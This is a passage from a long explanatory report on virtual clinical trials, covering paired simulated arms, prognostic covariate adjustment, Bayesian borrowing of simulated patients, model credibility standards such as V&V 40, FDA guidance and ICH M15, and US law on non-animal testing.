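Even when the model calculates the endpoint directly, its apparent accuracy depends on how the results are summarized. Nicolò and colleagues also simulated leuprolide, a prostate cancer drug that suppresses testosterone, and counted the patients whose level was below a set limit from day 28 to the end of the study. On a three-monthly schedule, 99.8% of virtual patients succeeded, compared with 96.8% of real ones, a difference the team reports as an error of 3%. But the relevant comparison for a screen meant to find failures is the failure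 rate, which was 16 times as high in real patients (3.2%) as in virtual ones (0.2%).

### The same patients in both arms

In an ordinary human trial, one arm may happen to contain sicker people than the other. Larger groups make this less likely but also cost more. A virtual trial can remove the problem by simulating each patient twice from the same starting point, once with the treatment and once with the control. Some human trials also give each person both the treatment and the control in turn, but the disease may change in between, and the effects of whichever came first may linger.

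Suppose that patients' final symptom scores have a standard deviation of σ = 10 in each arm, and that each arm has n = 100 patients. The standard error, which measures how much the estimated difference between the arms would vary if researchers repeated the trial with new patients, is

σ · √(2/n) = 10 · √(2/100) = 1.41

if the two arms contain different people. If the same 100 virtual patients serve in both arms, and their scores in the two arms have a correlation of r = 0.9, it is

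σ · √(2(1 − r)/n) = 10 · √(0.2/100) = 0.45

Pairing helps because a patient who does badly without treatment usually does comparatively badly with it too, so subtracting one result from the other removes most of the variation between patients. With separate arms, the trial would need 1,000 patients in each to reach the same precision. Nicolò and colleagues instead copied AFFIRM's design, with separate groups in a 2-to-1 ratio. Their 95% confidence interval for the relapse-free share of the untreated group ran from 25% to 55%.

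If the model includes chance events, such as relapses, both runs of a patient should use the same random numbers wherever possible. Otherwise, the two runs will differ partly by chance.

Pairing also shows how individuals respond. If a treatment improves half the patients by 5 points and worsens the other half by 5, the average effect is zero, and a human trial with separate arms may not reveal the harm. A paired virtual trial shows it directly if the model contains whatever makes the two groups respond differently. Pathmanathan and colleagues add that each virtual patient can receive every combination of several treatments. Testing every combination of ten interacting brain edits would take 1,024 runs per model, including one with no edits.

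None of this corrects an error in the model's treatment effect. Suppose the treatment really lowers the score by 5 points, but a wrong equation makes the model predict 8. The table shows how extra precision affects this systematic error of 3 points. The last column gives the combined error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared systematic and random errors.

| Virtual trial | Standard error | 95% interval for the effect | Total error |
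|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients in each of two separate arms | 1.41 | 5.2 to 10.8 | 3.32 |
| The same 100 patients in both arms | 0.45 | 7.1 to 8.9 | 3.03 |
| The same 10,000 patients in both arms | 0.045 | 7.9 to 8.1 | 3.00 |

Going from 100 paired patients to 10,000 makes the interval ten times narrower but reduces the total error by only about 1%. The interval excludes the true value of 5 in all three trials, most strongly in the largest. If a model subtracted exactly the same amount from every patient's score, r would be 1 and the standard error would be zero, so two virtual patients would give the same answer as two million, with the same apparent certainty.

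Some errors cancel when the two arms are compared. If the model makes every score in both arms 3 points too high, the difference between the arms is still correct. In the multiple sclerosis trial, the model was wrong only about treated patients, so its error remained in the difference.

Supporters of virtual trials often emphasise their size. Slides from the FDA contrast about 300 patients in a clinical trial with thousands of simulations, and *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* lists larger cohorts among the method's greatest advantages. Large numbers are useful for finding rare combinations. A study of Micra, a pacemaker that sits entirely inside the heart, ran 50 million simulations to estimate how often the metal hooks holding it in place would break. It needed many runs because a fracture may require both unusually weak metal and unusually strong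 movement.

### Predicting the untreated course

One way to use an imperfect model safely is to ask it only how each participant in a human trial would do without the treatment. In prognostic covariate adjustment, researchers train a model on past patients who received a placebo or standard care. They use it to calculate a prognostic score mᵢ for each new participant from measurements taken before the trial assigns treatments. At the end they fit the equation

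yᵢ = a + b·Tᵢ + c·mᵢ + eᵢ

where yᵢ is the participant's actual outcome, Tᵢ is 1 for the treatment and 0 for the control, and eᵢ is the variation left over. The treatment effect is b. If the score has a correlation of r with the outcome, it explains a share r² of the variance and leaves 1 − r². The sample needed for a given precision is proportional to the remaining variance, so it falls by roughly the same factor. A trial that would need 1,000 participants without any adjustment needs about 840 if r = 0.4, and 360 if r = 0.8.

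A poor model does little damage here because the trial assigns treatments at random. If every score is 3 points too high, the intercept a offsets the error. If the scores are useless, their coefficient c comes out close to zero, and the trial is about as precise as it would have been without them. Neither problem creates a false treatment effect.

In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, accepted a version of the method called PROCOVA for the main analysis of phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test. In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), EMA agreed that in sufficiently large trials, the false positive rate and the absence of bias don't depend on how well the model predicts. The prediction can come from any type of model, including a mechanistic one,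 but researchers must build the model without data from the new trial and fix it in advance.

EMA was more careful about the promised reduction in sample size. A model often predicts its own training data better than it predicts new patients. A team that expects a correlation of r = 0.4 and gets 0.2 will have recruited too few people, and the trial may end without a clear answer. PROCOVA therefore multiplies the expected correlation by a safety factor. The applicant's rule of thumb was a factor close to 1 if the model had been checked extensively on outside data, and perhaps 0.5 if it was built and checked on the same dataset. With an expected r of 0.4, a factor of 0.9 raises the planned sample from 840 to 870, and a factor of 0.5 raises it to 960. EMA also wants trials to remain large enough to collect safety data, even if the main endpoint needs fewer patients.

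Trials can already adjust for simple measurements such as a patient's starting score. If that score alone has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, adjusting for it reduces the sample to 910, and a prognostic score with r = 0.4 lowers it by only another 70 people. EMA expects an advantage over ordinary adjustment mainly when the model captures nonlinear relationships. The applicant's examples from Alzheimer's disease had correlations of around 0.4. Such scores seem to be little used so far. Notes from a May 2026 meeting of European regulators and industry statisticians, published by EFSPI (2026), mention only a few submissions that combine several measurements into one prognostic score.

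### Simulated patients as discounted evidence

Bayesian borrowing gives the model more influence, because its predictions about the treatment become part of the evidence. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution representing what researchers believe before the trial, and updates it with the trial's data. Simulated patients can supply the prior, but they shouldn't count as much as real ones. The power prior reduces their weight by raising the likelihood of the simulated data to a power between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the same as scaling down the numbers of patients and events. With a power of 0.1, 500 virtual patients with one event count as 50 patients with 0.1 events.

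Haddad, Himes and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporation of stochastic engineering models as prior information*, let the agreement between simulated and real results determine the discount. Their example was the fracture of defibrillator leads, the wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. *Bayesian Augmented Clinical Trials in TB Therapeutic Vaccination* gives a version of the rule:

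m = h(p) · m_max

m is the number of patients that the virtual cohort counts as, and m_max is the maximum the researchers allow. The analysis estimates the endpoint separately from the virtual and the human data, and p is the probability that one is lower than the other. If the estimates agree, p is near one half and the weight h(p) is near 1. If they disagree strongly, p is near 0 or 1 and the weight is near 0. Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that the rule for lead fracture was deliberately lopsided because it is safer for a model to predict too many failures than too few.

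Suppose 5 leads break among 500 real patients, a rate of 1%, and 1 breaks among 500 virtual patients. Pooling the two groups without a discount gives 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%, which makes the lead look much safer than it was in people. If the discount makes the 500 virtual patients count as 50, their one break counts as 0.1, and the estimate is 5.1 in 550, or 0.93%.

Medtronic, a device manufacturer, has used the method in a real trial of a thin new lead. The company recalled an earlier thin lead in 2007 because its wires broke too often. *Rationale and design of the Lead Evaluation for Defibrillation and Reliability study* (Crossley, Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes how software creates each virtual patient by randomly choosing the lead's resistance to fatigue, its curvature in the body and the patient's level of activity, then calculates the expected time to fracture. The resistance values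 come from bending leads on a test bench until they break, and the curvature values come from images of patients, so the conversion to an endpoint depends more on measured physics than in most virtual trials.

The trial team planned to enrol 500 to 900 people and capped the virtual cohort at 500. The virtual patients contribute only to the estimate of fractures, which the team planned to calculate both with and without them. The main safety test, freedom from major complications at six months, uses only real patients.

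*Creation and application of virtual patient cohorts of heart models* describes this approach as powerful because it reduces the validation a model needs before use. That argument is weaker for rare events. Suppose the model predicts one fracture per 500 patients, but the real rate is three times as high. A trial of 500 people would still have about a 20% chance of recording at most one fracture. The real and simulated results would then seem to agree, and the virtual patients would keep most of their weight when they should have very little.

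Researchers also disagree about false positives. PROCOVA's developers told EMA that borrowing methods in general cannot strictly control them. Haddad and colleagues report that their design can need fewer patients while keeping the false-positive rate under control, although the rate varies with the discount rule. Both claims can be true, because designers can test a rule in the scenarios they think plausible, but those tests don't guarantee control in all others. Regulators have to judge whether the designers chose the right scenarios. According to slides on NCIP Hub (2019), FDA staff found a mock submission of a lead-fracture trial challenging and needed clinicians, statisticians and engineers to review it.

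External control arms consist of real patients from medical records or earlier trials, unlike simulated patients, though some papers call both "synthetic". *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development* (Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 24 external control arms in applications for cancer drugs that EMA approved. EMA did not consider about a third of the arms supportive, so even data from real patients can be a poor substitute for a proper control group.

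Prognostic adjustment and borrowing can reduce the number of people exposed to a treatment, but both still need some people to receive it, so neither can show whether the first exposure is safe. Researchers screening brain edits on partial brain models would have to make that judgment without results from a whole emulation to correct it.

### What simulated protocols leave out

Simulated patients usually follow the protocol exactly, whereas real patients forget doses or take them late. If 80% of patients take a drug properly, and it works in 90% of them and in nobody else, it will work in 72% of all patients. Ignoring missed doses is reasonable when estimating the most a drug can do, but that estimate doesn't predict how well the drug will work in a clinic.

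Devices and scans depend on the skill of the people who use them. A surgeon may place a lead badly, and a radiologist may overlook a lesion. Some virtual trials include a model of the clinician, as VICTRE did with its image-reading program, but Pathmanathan and colleagues know of no such model validated on independent data.

The placebo response can distort a comparison even if the drug's equations are correct. Suppose anxiety scores fall by 12 points on a drug and by 8 on a placebo. A modeller who fits the drug's effect to the 12-point fall, then compares it with virtual patients who receive nothing, will report a benefit of 12 points instead of 4. The control group in the multiple sclerosis simulation received nothing, while AFFIRM's received a placebo. This difference probably matters less for relapses than it would for anxiety or pain, which patients rate themselves.

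Dropout is easy to simulate if people leave at random. To plan the lead trial, Crossley and colleagues assumed that 4% of patients would have left after one month and 10% after a year. But people may leave because the treatment makes them ill, and those who remain then look healthier than the original group. Simulating this requires a model of side effects and of how much people will tolerate. Human studies can also mishandle dropout. The EMA criticised the Alzheimer's analysis in the PROCOVA application for excluding patients who had dropped out, and said this would be unacceptable in a regulatory submission.

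Simulation could be most useful for slow effects, since a computer can simulate ten years of bending a lead in much less time. Crossley and colleagues plan to extend their fracture predictions beyond the trial's follow-up if the early data agree with the model. But early agreement doesn't test a process that begins later, such as a material that starts to degrade after five years. Similarly, a brain might adapt to an edit over months, and a partial model would miss this if it ran for only a few simulated minutes or had fixed connections.

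## How a model is judged credible enough for a decision

Every virtual trial leaves something out, so engineers and regulators judge a model by whether it is accurate enough for a particular decision. They call it credible if the evidence justifies trusting its predictions in a given context of use. The context of use describes the model's role in answering a question, including what it simulates, which outputs count, and what other evidence bears on the answer. A model may be credible for choosing between prototypes but not for replacing a safety test.

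### Verification, validation and uncertainty

One example is a stent, a metal mesh tube that holds an artery open. Each heartbeat squeezes and releases it, and after millions of cycles the metal may crack. Engineers can calculate how much the stress in the metal swings with each beat and compare this with the largest swing the metal can survive indefinitely. If a model gives a swing of 300 megapascals (MPa) and the limit is 400 MPa, the ratio of limit to swing, called the safety factor, is 1.33. If the safety factor is below 1, the stent will eventually break.

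Verification checks that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. Part of this is code verification, which looks for mistakes in the program by giving it problems with known answers. If no suitable problem exists, programmers can manufacture one. To test a program that solves dy/dt = −y + s(t), they might choose the answer y = t² and work out that s must be 2t + t². They then run the program with this s and check that it returns t². Aycock, Battisti and colleagues (2024), in *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials*, point out that such tests require knowing exactly which equations the software solves, which can be hard to find out for commercial programs.

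The other part, calculation verification, estimates the numerical error in a particular simulation. The software divides the stent into small blocks, and blocks that are too large average out the high stress at sharp corners. If repeatedly halving the block size gives peak stresses of 240, 285, 296 and 299 MPa, each change is about a quarter of the one before, so the stress is settling near 300 MPa. Modellers often run this check for one representative patient, but Pathmanathan and colleagues warn that a block size that keeps the error below 1% in that patient may produce much larger errors in others. They suggest repeating the check on a random sample of the cohort, or on the patients likely to be hardest to simulate.

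Validation compares the model's predictions with observations from the real system. For the stent, engineers could squeeze samples on a test bench and measure how the metal deforms. A model can pass every verification test and still fail validation, because the computer may be correctly solving equations that don't describe the real stent accurately.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how uncertain a model's inputs are and calculates how uncertain they make its output. Suppose the stress swing has a standard deviation of 30 MPa between patients, and the metal's limit has a standard deviation of 40 MPa between stents. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions, the gap between limit and swing averages 100 MPa, with a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50 MPa. The swing exceeds the limit in about 2.3% of patients, and their stents will break. That is a higher failure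 rate than a safety factor of 1.33 might suggest. The 2.3% accounts only for the variation that the engineers included, and it would be far too low if arteries also bent the stent in a way the model ignored.

### How risk sets the standard of evidence

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard to help medical device makers decide how much of this checking to do. Its central idea is model risk, the possibility that relying on a model leads to a wrong decision and then to harm. Model risk depends on how much the model counts relative to other evidence (its influence) and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the checks should be.

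Aycock and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, offer example scales for influence and consequence. Influence has six levels, from none, where the simulation is only supplementary information, to high, where there is no other evidence. To rate the consequence, they grade the severity of each possible injury from minor to fatal and its probability from below 0.01% to 10% or more, and combine the two grades in a grid. A second grid combines consequence with influence to give the model risk. These grids make people's reasoning visible but not objective, and two competent teams could easily put the same stent in different squares.

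The consequence of a wrong decision doesn't depend on how anyone uses the model. If a manufacturer wrongly concludes that its stent is strong enough, a fracture harms the patient just as much whether the evidence came from a computer or a test bench. Adding bench tests lowers the model risk only by reducing the model's influence. Likewise, a harmful brain edit would be just as bad for the emulation whichever partial model had passed it. If the edit could cause severe suffering, operators could lower the model risk only by finding evidence that didn't come from the model.

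### The FDA's nine steps for devices

In November 2023, the FDA issued *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which adapts V&V 40 for manufacturers. Pathmanathan (2024) explains the guidance's nine steps in a webinar of the same title.

The manufacturer first states the question of interest, which should be about the real world and narrower than "Is the device safe?" Pathmanathan's example is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading it is likely to undergo. The manufacturer then states the context of use, and after that assesses the model risk.

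In the fourth step, the manufacturer chooses what evidence to collect. V&V 40 implicitly assumes that modellers will validate against well-controlled bench tests designed for the purpose. This is often impossible for a model of a patient, so the FDA recognises eight categories of evidence:

- code verification
- calibration, meaning how well the model fits the data used to tune it
- comparison with bench tests
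- comparison with measurements in living bodies
- comparison with population data
- emergent behaviour, such as a known effect that appears in the simulation although nobody built it in
- scientific arguments that the model is plausible
- numerical accuracy and uncertainty in the simulations that will answer the question

The FDA recommends that every submission cover both kinds of verification. It also recommends validation or other evidence that the model can reproduce real behaviour. This other evidence may come from calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility, and it is usually weaker than validation. For example, Chase and colleagues' glucose model fitted its own data almost perfectly because one parameter could change every hour, so the close fit was weak evidence for the model.

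In the fifth step, the manufacturer sets a target for each piece of evidence. For a bench test, it might define three levels of rigour: one sample, several samples, or enough for a statistically meaningful result. A higher model risk calls for a higher level. In the sixth step, the manufacturer argues that the planned evidence will be sufficient if the results are as expected. The FDA recommends asking for its feedback at this point. The seventh step is to carry out the plan.

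In the eighth step, the manufacturer assesses whether the actual results are good enough, including how close the predictions come to any safety limit. In the ninth, it writes a self-contained report on credibility, separate from the results of the simulation study. Having to justify the plan in advance makes it harder for the manufacturer to relax its targets later. But a manufacturer that misses its targets can still argue that the model is adequate, so much depends on the reviewers' judgement.

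The guidance applies to physics-based and mechanistic models, and to the mechanistic parts of hybrid ones. It deliberately omits standalone statistical and machine-learning models, as well as the level of credibility a submission needs. A manufacturer can therefore follow all nine steps without knowing whether the result will satisfy the FDA.

### One stent model, two decisions

Suppose engineers have three stent designs, and their model predicts stress swings of 400, 350 and 300 MPa. They could use the model to decide which design to build and test, or as the only evidence that the chosen design won't break in patients.

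| | Design aid | Sole safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which design should go to the test bench? | Will design C resist fatigue fracture in patients? |
| Model's influence | High, because nothing else decides the choice | High, because there is no other evidence |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | A wasted prototype and some delay | Broken stents, blocked arteries, perhaps deaths |
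| Model risk | Low to medium | High |
| Reasonable evidence | A check on block size, and correct rankings of a few older stents | Full verification, bench tests on many samples, loads measured in patients, uncertainty quantification |

The model has the same influence in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the consequence. Pathmanathan's own fatigue example would fall between the two columns. Its consequence is as serious as in the right-hand column, but the model has less influence because the example combines its predictions with physical fatigue tests.

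Now suppose the model ignores how the artery bends when the patient moves, so every real swing is 40% larger than predicted. The true values are 560, 490 and 420 MPa. The model still works as a design aid, because C is still the best of the three. If the bench test includes bending, it will show that C isn't strong enough, and the engineers can try again. But the model would be dangerous as the only evidence of safety, because it gives C a safety factor of 1.33 when the true figure is 400/420, or 0.95, so on average the stents are loaded beyond their limit.

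The size of the margin matters too. If the model had predicted a swing of 150 MPa, the same 40% error would have meant a true swing of 210 MPa and a safety factor of 1.9. A crude model can be enough to show that a very strong stent won't break. This is a good reason for the FDA not to set one accuracy requirement for all models.

### The extra layers of a virtual trial

In addition to a model of the stent, a virtual stent trial needs models of patients, how the stent and the patient affect each other, how patients vary, and how physical results translate into an endpoint. Aycock and colleagues add a model of how clinicians decide where and how to place the device. Like Pathmanathan and colleagues, they recommend testing each part separately before testing the whole trial. The two recommendations aren't independent, because Pathmanathan belongs to both teams.

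The table shows how the stent trial could pass at each layer and fail at the next.

| Layer | What researchers can compare it with | How it could fail although earlier layers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Bench tests of the real device | The model misjudges how the metal deforms |
| Individual patient | Measurements from the same person that modellers did not use to build the model | The stent is right, but the artery moves too little |
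| Treatment and patient together | Scans taken after a real operation | Both are right alone, but the stent straightens the artery and changes the load |
| Cohort | The spread of results in a real population | Each patient is realistic, but none has a badly hardened artery |
| Endpoint conversion | Outcomes in a separate group of patients | The fractures are right, but few of them cause symptoms |

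The treatment layer is usually the easiest to check. For example, researchers can test a model of how an implant heats up in an MRI scanner by putting the real implant in a salty gel and measuring the heating. Models of patients are harder to check. The FD-PASS team's blood-flow model was tested against flow in a glass copy of an aneurysm, the bulge the device treats. In another study, researchers modeled the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, in seven patients. They built each model from the patient's response to one pattern of electrical pacing, then tested it against the same patient's response to a second pattern. This is a stronger test than refitting the first pattern, because the model has to predict what happens when conditions change.

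Some modellers instead compare an "average" virtual patient with average clinical data. Pathmanathan and colleagues caution that an average patient may not give the average result. Suppose the stress on a stent is 200 MPa in half of all patients and 440 MPa in the other half, so that it is 320 MPa in the average patient. If the stent breaks above 400 MPa, it survives in the average patient but breaks in half of the real ones.

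At the cohort layer, researchers compare whole distributions, and how serious a mismatch is depends on its type. Virtual cohorts often vary less than real populations. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that a cohort with the right average but too little variation might help to design a trial, though it probably shouldn't replace one. Too much variation can be acceptable in a safety study, where including a few unrealistic extremes is less harmful than missing real ones. A difference in averages is harder to interpret. The model may be wrong, but the difference may also come from small samples, and two clinical studies at different hospitals would often disagree too.

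Researchers should also check whether outputs vary together as they do in people. Women have smaller hearts than men on average, and their hearts also differ electrically, so heart size and electrical properties should be related in the virtual cohort too. The work grows quickly with the number of outputs, because 5 outputs have 10 pairs to compare and 20 have 190.

The endpoint conversion is often the weakest step, and the FDA's 2023 guidance largely doesn't cover it because the conversion is usually statistical. Researchers can still test it with standard statistical methods, such as fitting the conversion on one group of patients and checking it on another.

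Pathmanathan and colleagues think that checking whether the whole virtual trial reproduces a human one should support the separate checks of each layer, not replace them, because a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the patient models underestimate the load on a stent by 20%, and the stent model overestimates the stress from a given load by 25%. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the errors cancel, so the trial predicts the right stress for an existing stent and reproduces its human results. The engineers then simulate a new, simpler stent, for which the stent model calculates stress accurately. Only the 20% error in the load remains, so if the true stress is 450 MPa, the model predicts 360 MPa, and a stent that will break can appear safe.

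A sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs and records how much the output changes. It can show which layers of the model would benefit most from better data. If doubling the friction between stent and artery hardly changes the result, for example, a rough estimate of friction will do.

A more basic problem with new devices is that nobody has yet treated patients with them. Aycock and colleagues propose gathering the missing data in stages. Animal studies and small early human studies can test the models of the patient and of the patient with the device. Later human studies can test the endpoint conversion and eventually the full virtual trial. This is sensible for making the main human trial smaller, but a screen meant to protect the first recipient of a device or a brain edit has to rely on the lower layers.

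### Credibility rules for drug models

In March 2026 the FDA published a draft titled *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development*. New approach methodologies (NAMs) is the FDA's term for newer, mostly non-animal test methods, such as cells on chips and computer models. The draft lists four considerations. The first is the context of use, or what the method will be used for, such as choosing a starting dose or deciding how closely to monitor people in a trial. The second is human biological relevance, or whether the method represents the biology that matters. For example, a test for liver damage should contain the relevant types of liver cell and reproduce functions such as making albumin, a blood protein.

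The third consideration, technical characterisation, covers whether the results are reliable and repeatable, and how sensitive and specific the method is for the stated use. The fourth is whether the method is fit for purpose. Where an established test exists, the FDA recommends showing that the NAM assesses risk at least as well. A NAM can also fill a gap in existing tests or confirm their findings.

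Developers don't always have to validate a new approach methodology (NAM) before submitting its results. The FDA will consider results from an unvalidated method together with everything else known about the drug, and says these results may sometimes be enough to settle a specific concern. Validation is separate from qualification, a formal FDA decision that a tool can be relied on for a stated use in drug development.

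Fierce Biotech reports that Vanda Pharmaceuticals criticised the draft for "vague validation requirements" and for lacking a clear example of a NAM that fully replaces an animal test. The second complaint seems overstated, since the draft says the FDA has accepted skin-allergy tests on reconstructed human skin in place of mouse tests. The first is stronger. The draft calls a method fit for purpose if it helps the FDA's drug centre make regulatory decisions, which gives developers little guidance on what standard to meet, and it sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. Much of its technical advice is about living cells, including details such as culture medium and batch numbers. It doesn't explain how to check a numerical solution or handle parameters that the data cannot determine.

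However, a single pass mark would not suit every decision. A model that misses 10% of drugs that harm the liver could be useful for deciding how often to take blood samples in a trial, but unacceptable as the only check before the first dose. Additional worked examples would probably help developers more than a single pass mark. The guidance was still a draft when National Law Review (2026) discussed it after a related FDA rule in September.

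Drug modellers also have a more detailed guideline, M15, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) records that ICH's regulatory members adopted it on 29 January 2026 and that it took effect in the EU on 23 July. The FDA issued the final US version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), in June as a recommendation that is not legally binding.

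M15 uses the main concepts of V&V 40 but covers many more kinds of model, including machine learning. Developers rate influence, consequence and model risk as low, medium or high, and justify each rating. If the model is the only evidence for a decision, its influence should generally be rated high. M15 also adds a model impact rating for how far the proposal departs from what regulators would normally expect.

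ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026) applies this to an invented drug for a chronic disease. Doctors give 4 mg per kilogram of body weight every four weeks, and the company wants to offer a fixed dose. Regulators would normally expect a new clinical study, but the company proposes to simulate drug levels in people of different weights instead, so the model impact is high.

The model risk is only medium, because the company already has a lot of human data. Trials tested repeated doses from 1 to 8 mg/kg. At 2 mg/kg, half the approved dose, 95% of patients still had drug levels in the effective range. At 8 mg/kg, about 10% had mild reactions to the infusion, compared with 5% at the approved dose, and nobody had a serious side effect. A fixed dose of 280 mg would give a 50 kg patient 5.6 mg/kg and a 100 kg patient 2.8 mg/kg. Both amounts are within the tested range, so the model mostly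 interpolates between doses that people have already taken. Serious but rare side effects remain possible at higher doses, so ICH rates the consequence of a wrong decision as medium rather than low.

The company must also state in advance how far the simulated drug levels may stray from the target range, and ICH would expect tighter limits if the model risk were higher. But ICH writes the limits as letters instead of numbers, to avoid setting a precedent for other drugs. M15 is clearer than the NAM draft about how to reason, but like that draft, it leaves the pass mark to case-by-case judgment.

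### Why credibility does not transfer

M15 distinguishes validation, which compares a model with data and existing knowledge, from applicability, which is whether the model and its data are adequate for each intended use. A model that is applicable to one question may fail on another that involves conditions in which nobody has tested it. Suppose a drug's true effect at concentration C is 10C/(1 + 0.1C), but a modeller uses the simpler formula 10C. At C = 1 the true effect is 9.1 and the prediction is 10, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. At C = 10 the true effect is 50 and the prediction is 100. The model's accuracy at low doses therefore doesn't justify using it to choose a high dose.

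The new question may also need a different output. A blood-flow model can accurately predict the average speed in an aneurysm and still misjudge the friction on the artery wall. That friction depends on how sharply the speed changes very close to the wall, where the simulation may need much smaller blocks. As the stent example showed, an error that doesn't affect how designs rank can still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether one of them is safe.

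Evidence from earlier studies can sometimes support a new use of a model. Researchers who study implant heating in MRI scanners share a set of 15 whole-body models, built from data on 12 people. Earlier studies have evaluated these body models, so researchers with a new implant often concentrate on validating the implant model. This is reasonable because the question, the physics and the body models stay the same and only the implant changes. The earlier evaluations would not support using the same body models to predict whether the implant will crack. According to National Law Review, the FDA similarly warns in its database of NAM uses that a method's appearance in an earlier regulatory review doesn't mean it has general approval.

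For a brain model, a change in the question could be easy to miss. Suppose a partial model has correctly ranked ten edits by how much they calm the amygdala in ordinary conditions. Using it to rank an eleventh edit of the same kind would be reasonable, but using it to rule out panic would need separate evidence. The ranking depends on typical responses, while panic might occur only under unusual stress or through a region the model leaves out.

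## What US law and regulators accept

The FDA accepted simulations well before US law named them in December 2022. In five of the best-known cases, all between 2008 and 2020, it let a model replace an animal test or part of the human evidence. Those decisions are a better guide than the law to what regulators will accept, because the law lets companies submit simulations but sets no standard for when one is good enough.

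### The words Congress changed

A company that wants to test a new drug in people must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application. From 1962, the law authorised the FDA to demand reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" adequate to justify the trial. U.S. Congress' *FDA Modernization Act 2.0* (2022), a bill the Senate passed that September, replaced this phrase with "nonclinical tests". Congress then put the change into section 3209 of a spending act, Public Law 117-328, which President Biden signed on 29 December 2022.

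FDA slides quote the definition Congress enacted, under which a nonclinical test is one "conducted in vitro, in silico, or in chemico, or a nonhuman in vivo test" and may take place before or during human trials. (*In chemico* tests use chemical reactions without living cells.) Its examples are cell-based assays, organ chips and similar systems, computer modelling, other biology-based methods such as bioprinting, and animal tests. Animal tests therefore remain a legal option, and the FDA does not have to accept any of the alternatives.

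Section 3209 covers drugs and biologics (products made from living sources, such as antibodies and vaccines). It also changed the rules for biosimilars, which are near-copies of existing biologics. Their makers previously had to submit animal studies unless the FDA decided otherwise. Now they must submit an assessment of toxicity, which can rely on laboratory analysis or human studies instead. Section 3209 didn't change the separate provisions for medical devices. It didn't shorten human testing either, and a company that wants to sell a new drug must still show in adequate and well-controlled trials that the drug works.

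Tobolowsky and Raver (2023), in *Separating the Hype from the Hyperbole Surrounding FDORA's Alternatives to Animal Testing*, point out that the law's old wording already left the choice of tests to the FDA, and they call the Act's change "mostly symbolic". Their reading fits the text better than the description supporters often give, and Fierce Biotech repeats, that the Act ended a legal requirement to test drugs on animals. The FDA's regulations also already allowed companies to submit *in vitro* studies. Still, a company that sees animals named in the law, and has years of work at stake, may run the animal study to be safe even if the FDA would have accepted something else.

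Tobolowsky and Raver also reported, in February 2023, that FDA reviewers were willing to discuss new methods with companies but had not yet let those methods replace animal tests to any measurable extent.

### The roadmap, the rule and an unfinished bill

In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal testing, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins designed to bind to one target. Animals are often poor models for these because an antibody designed for a human protein may not bind to the animal's version. The FDA hopes to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years.

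FDA's *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* supports this plan by claiming that over 90% of drugs that are safe in animals fail in humans. Animal tests could catch most harmful drugs and still leave a failure rate this high. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate drugs are harmful, and animal tests catch 240 of them while letting through 600 of the 700 harmless ones. People then receive 660 drugs. If only 60 of these are both safe and effective, 91% fail, even though the animal tests caught 80% of the harmful drugs. Most of the failures are harmless drugs that don't work. To find out whether computer models would do better, researchers would need to know the sensitivity and specificity of both methods on the same drugs.

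In April 2026, the FDA reviewed its progress on reducing animal testing. *FDA Releases Retrospective Report on Roadmap to Reduce Animal Testing* (Cobb, 2026) lists accomplishments including a permanent programme for evaluating novel tools, a database of acceptable methods and new guidance on antibodies. These make it easier for companies to skip animal studies, but they don't show how many have done so.

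On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a rule that aligns its regulations with the 2022 law. The rule replaces terms such as "animal studies" and "preclinical" with "nonclinical studies" and adds the law's definition. It leaves the standards of evidence unchanged and doesn't prohibit animal studies. National Law Review notes that the FDA says in the rule that animal studies may remain important where harm arises from complex interactions, including those between organs.

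The FDA issued this as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes it expects to meet no serious opposition. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless the FDA withdraws it. If the FDA receives significant adverse comments, it will withdraw the rule and begin the ordinary process using a companion proposal it has already published. On 24 November the FDA still listed the rule with no notice of withdrawal. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the rule, has since resigned, effective 4 December. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will replace him.

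Alongside the rule, the FDA launched a database with 25 examples of new approach methodologies from its published reviews. The term also covers tests on cells and organ chips, so the examples are not all virtual trials. The database probably overstates how often such methods succeed, because the FDA mostly publishes its reviews of products it has approved. Companies also have little reason to publicise simulations that failed to persuade the FDA.

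Congress may still order the FDA to make the same changes. U.S. Congress' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would give the agency one year to replace references to animals in 21 named provisions, and in any others where consistency requires it. The replacement would take effect immediately. The bill would also correct a mistake from 2022, when Congress added two subsections to the same law and labelled both (z).

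The Senate passed its version of the bill on 16 December 2025, according to The Lobby's *FDA Modernization Act 3.0*, and the House passed a nearly identical one on 20 July 2026. The Senate received the House bill the next day and must approve it before the president can sign it. In early November, Beagle Freedom Project's campaign page, *FDA Modernization Act*, still listed House passage as the latest step. The bill will lapse unless the Senate approves it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Senate passed an earlier version in December 2024, but the House never voted on it.

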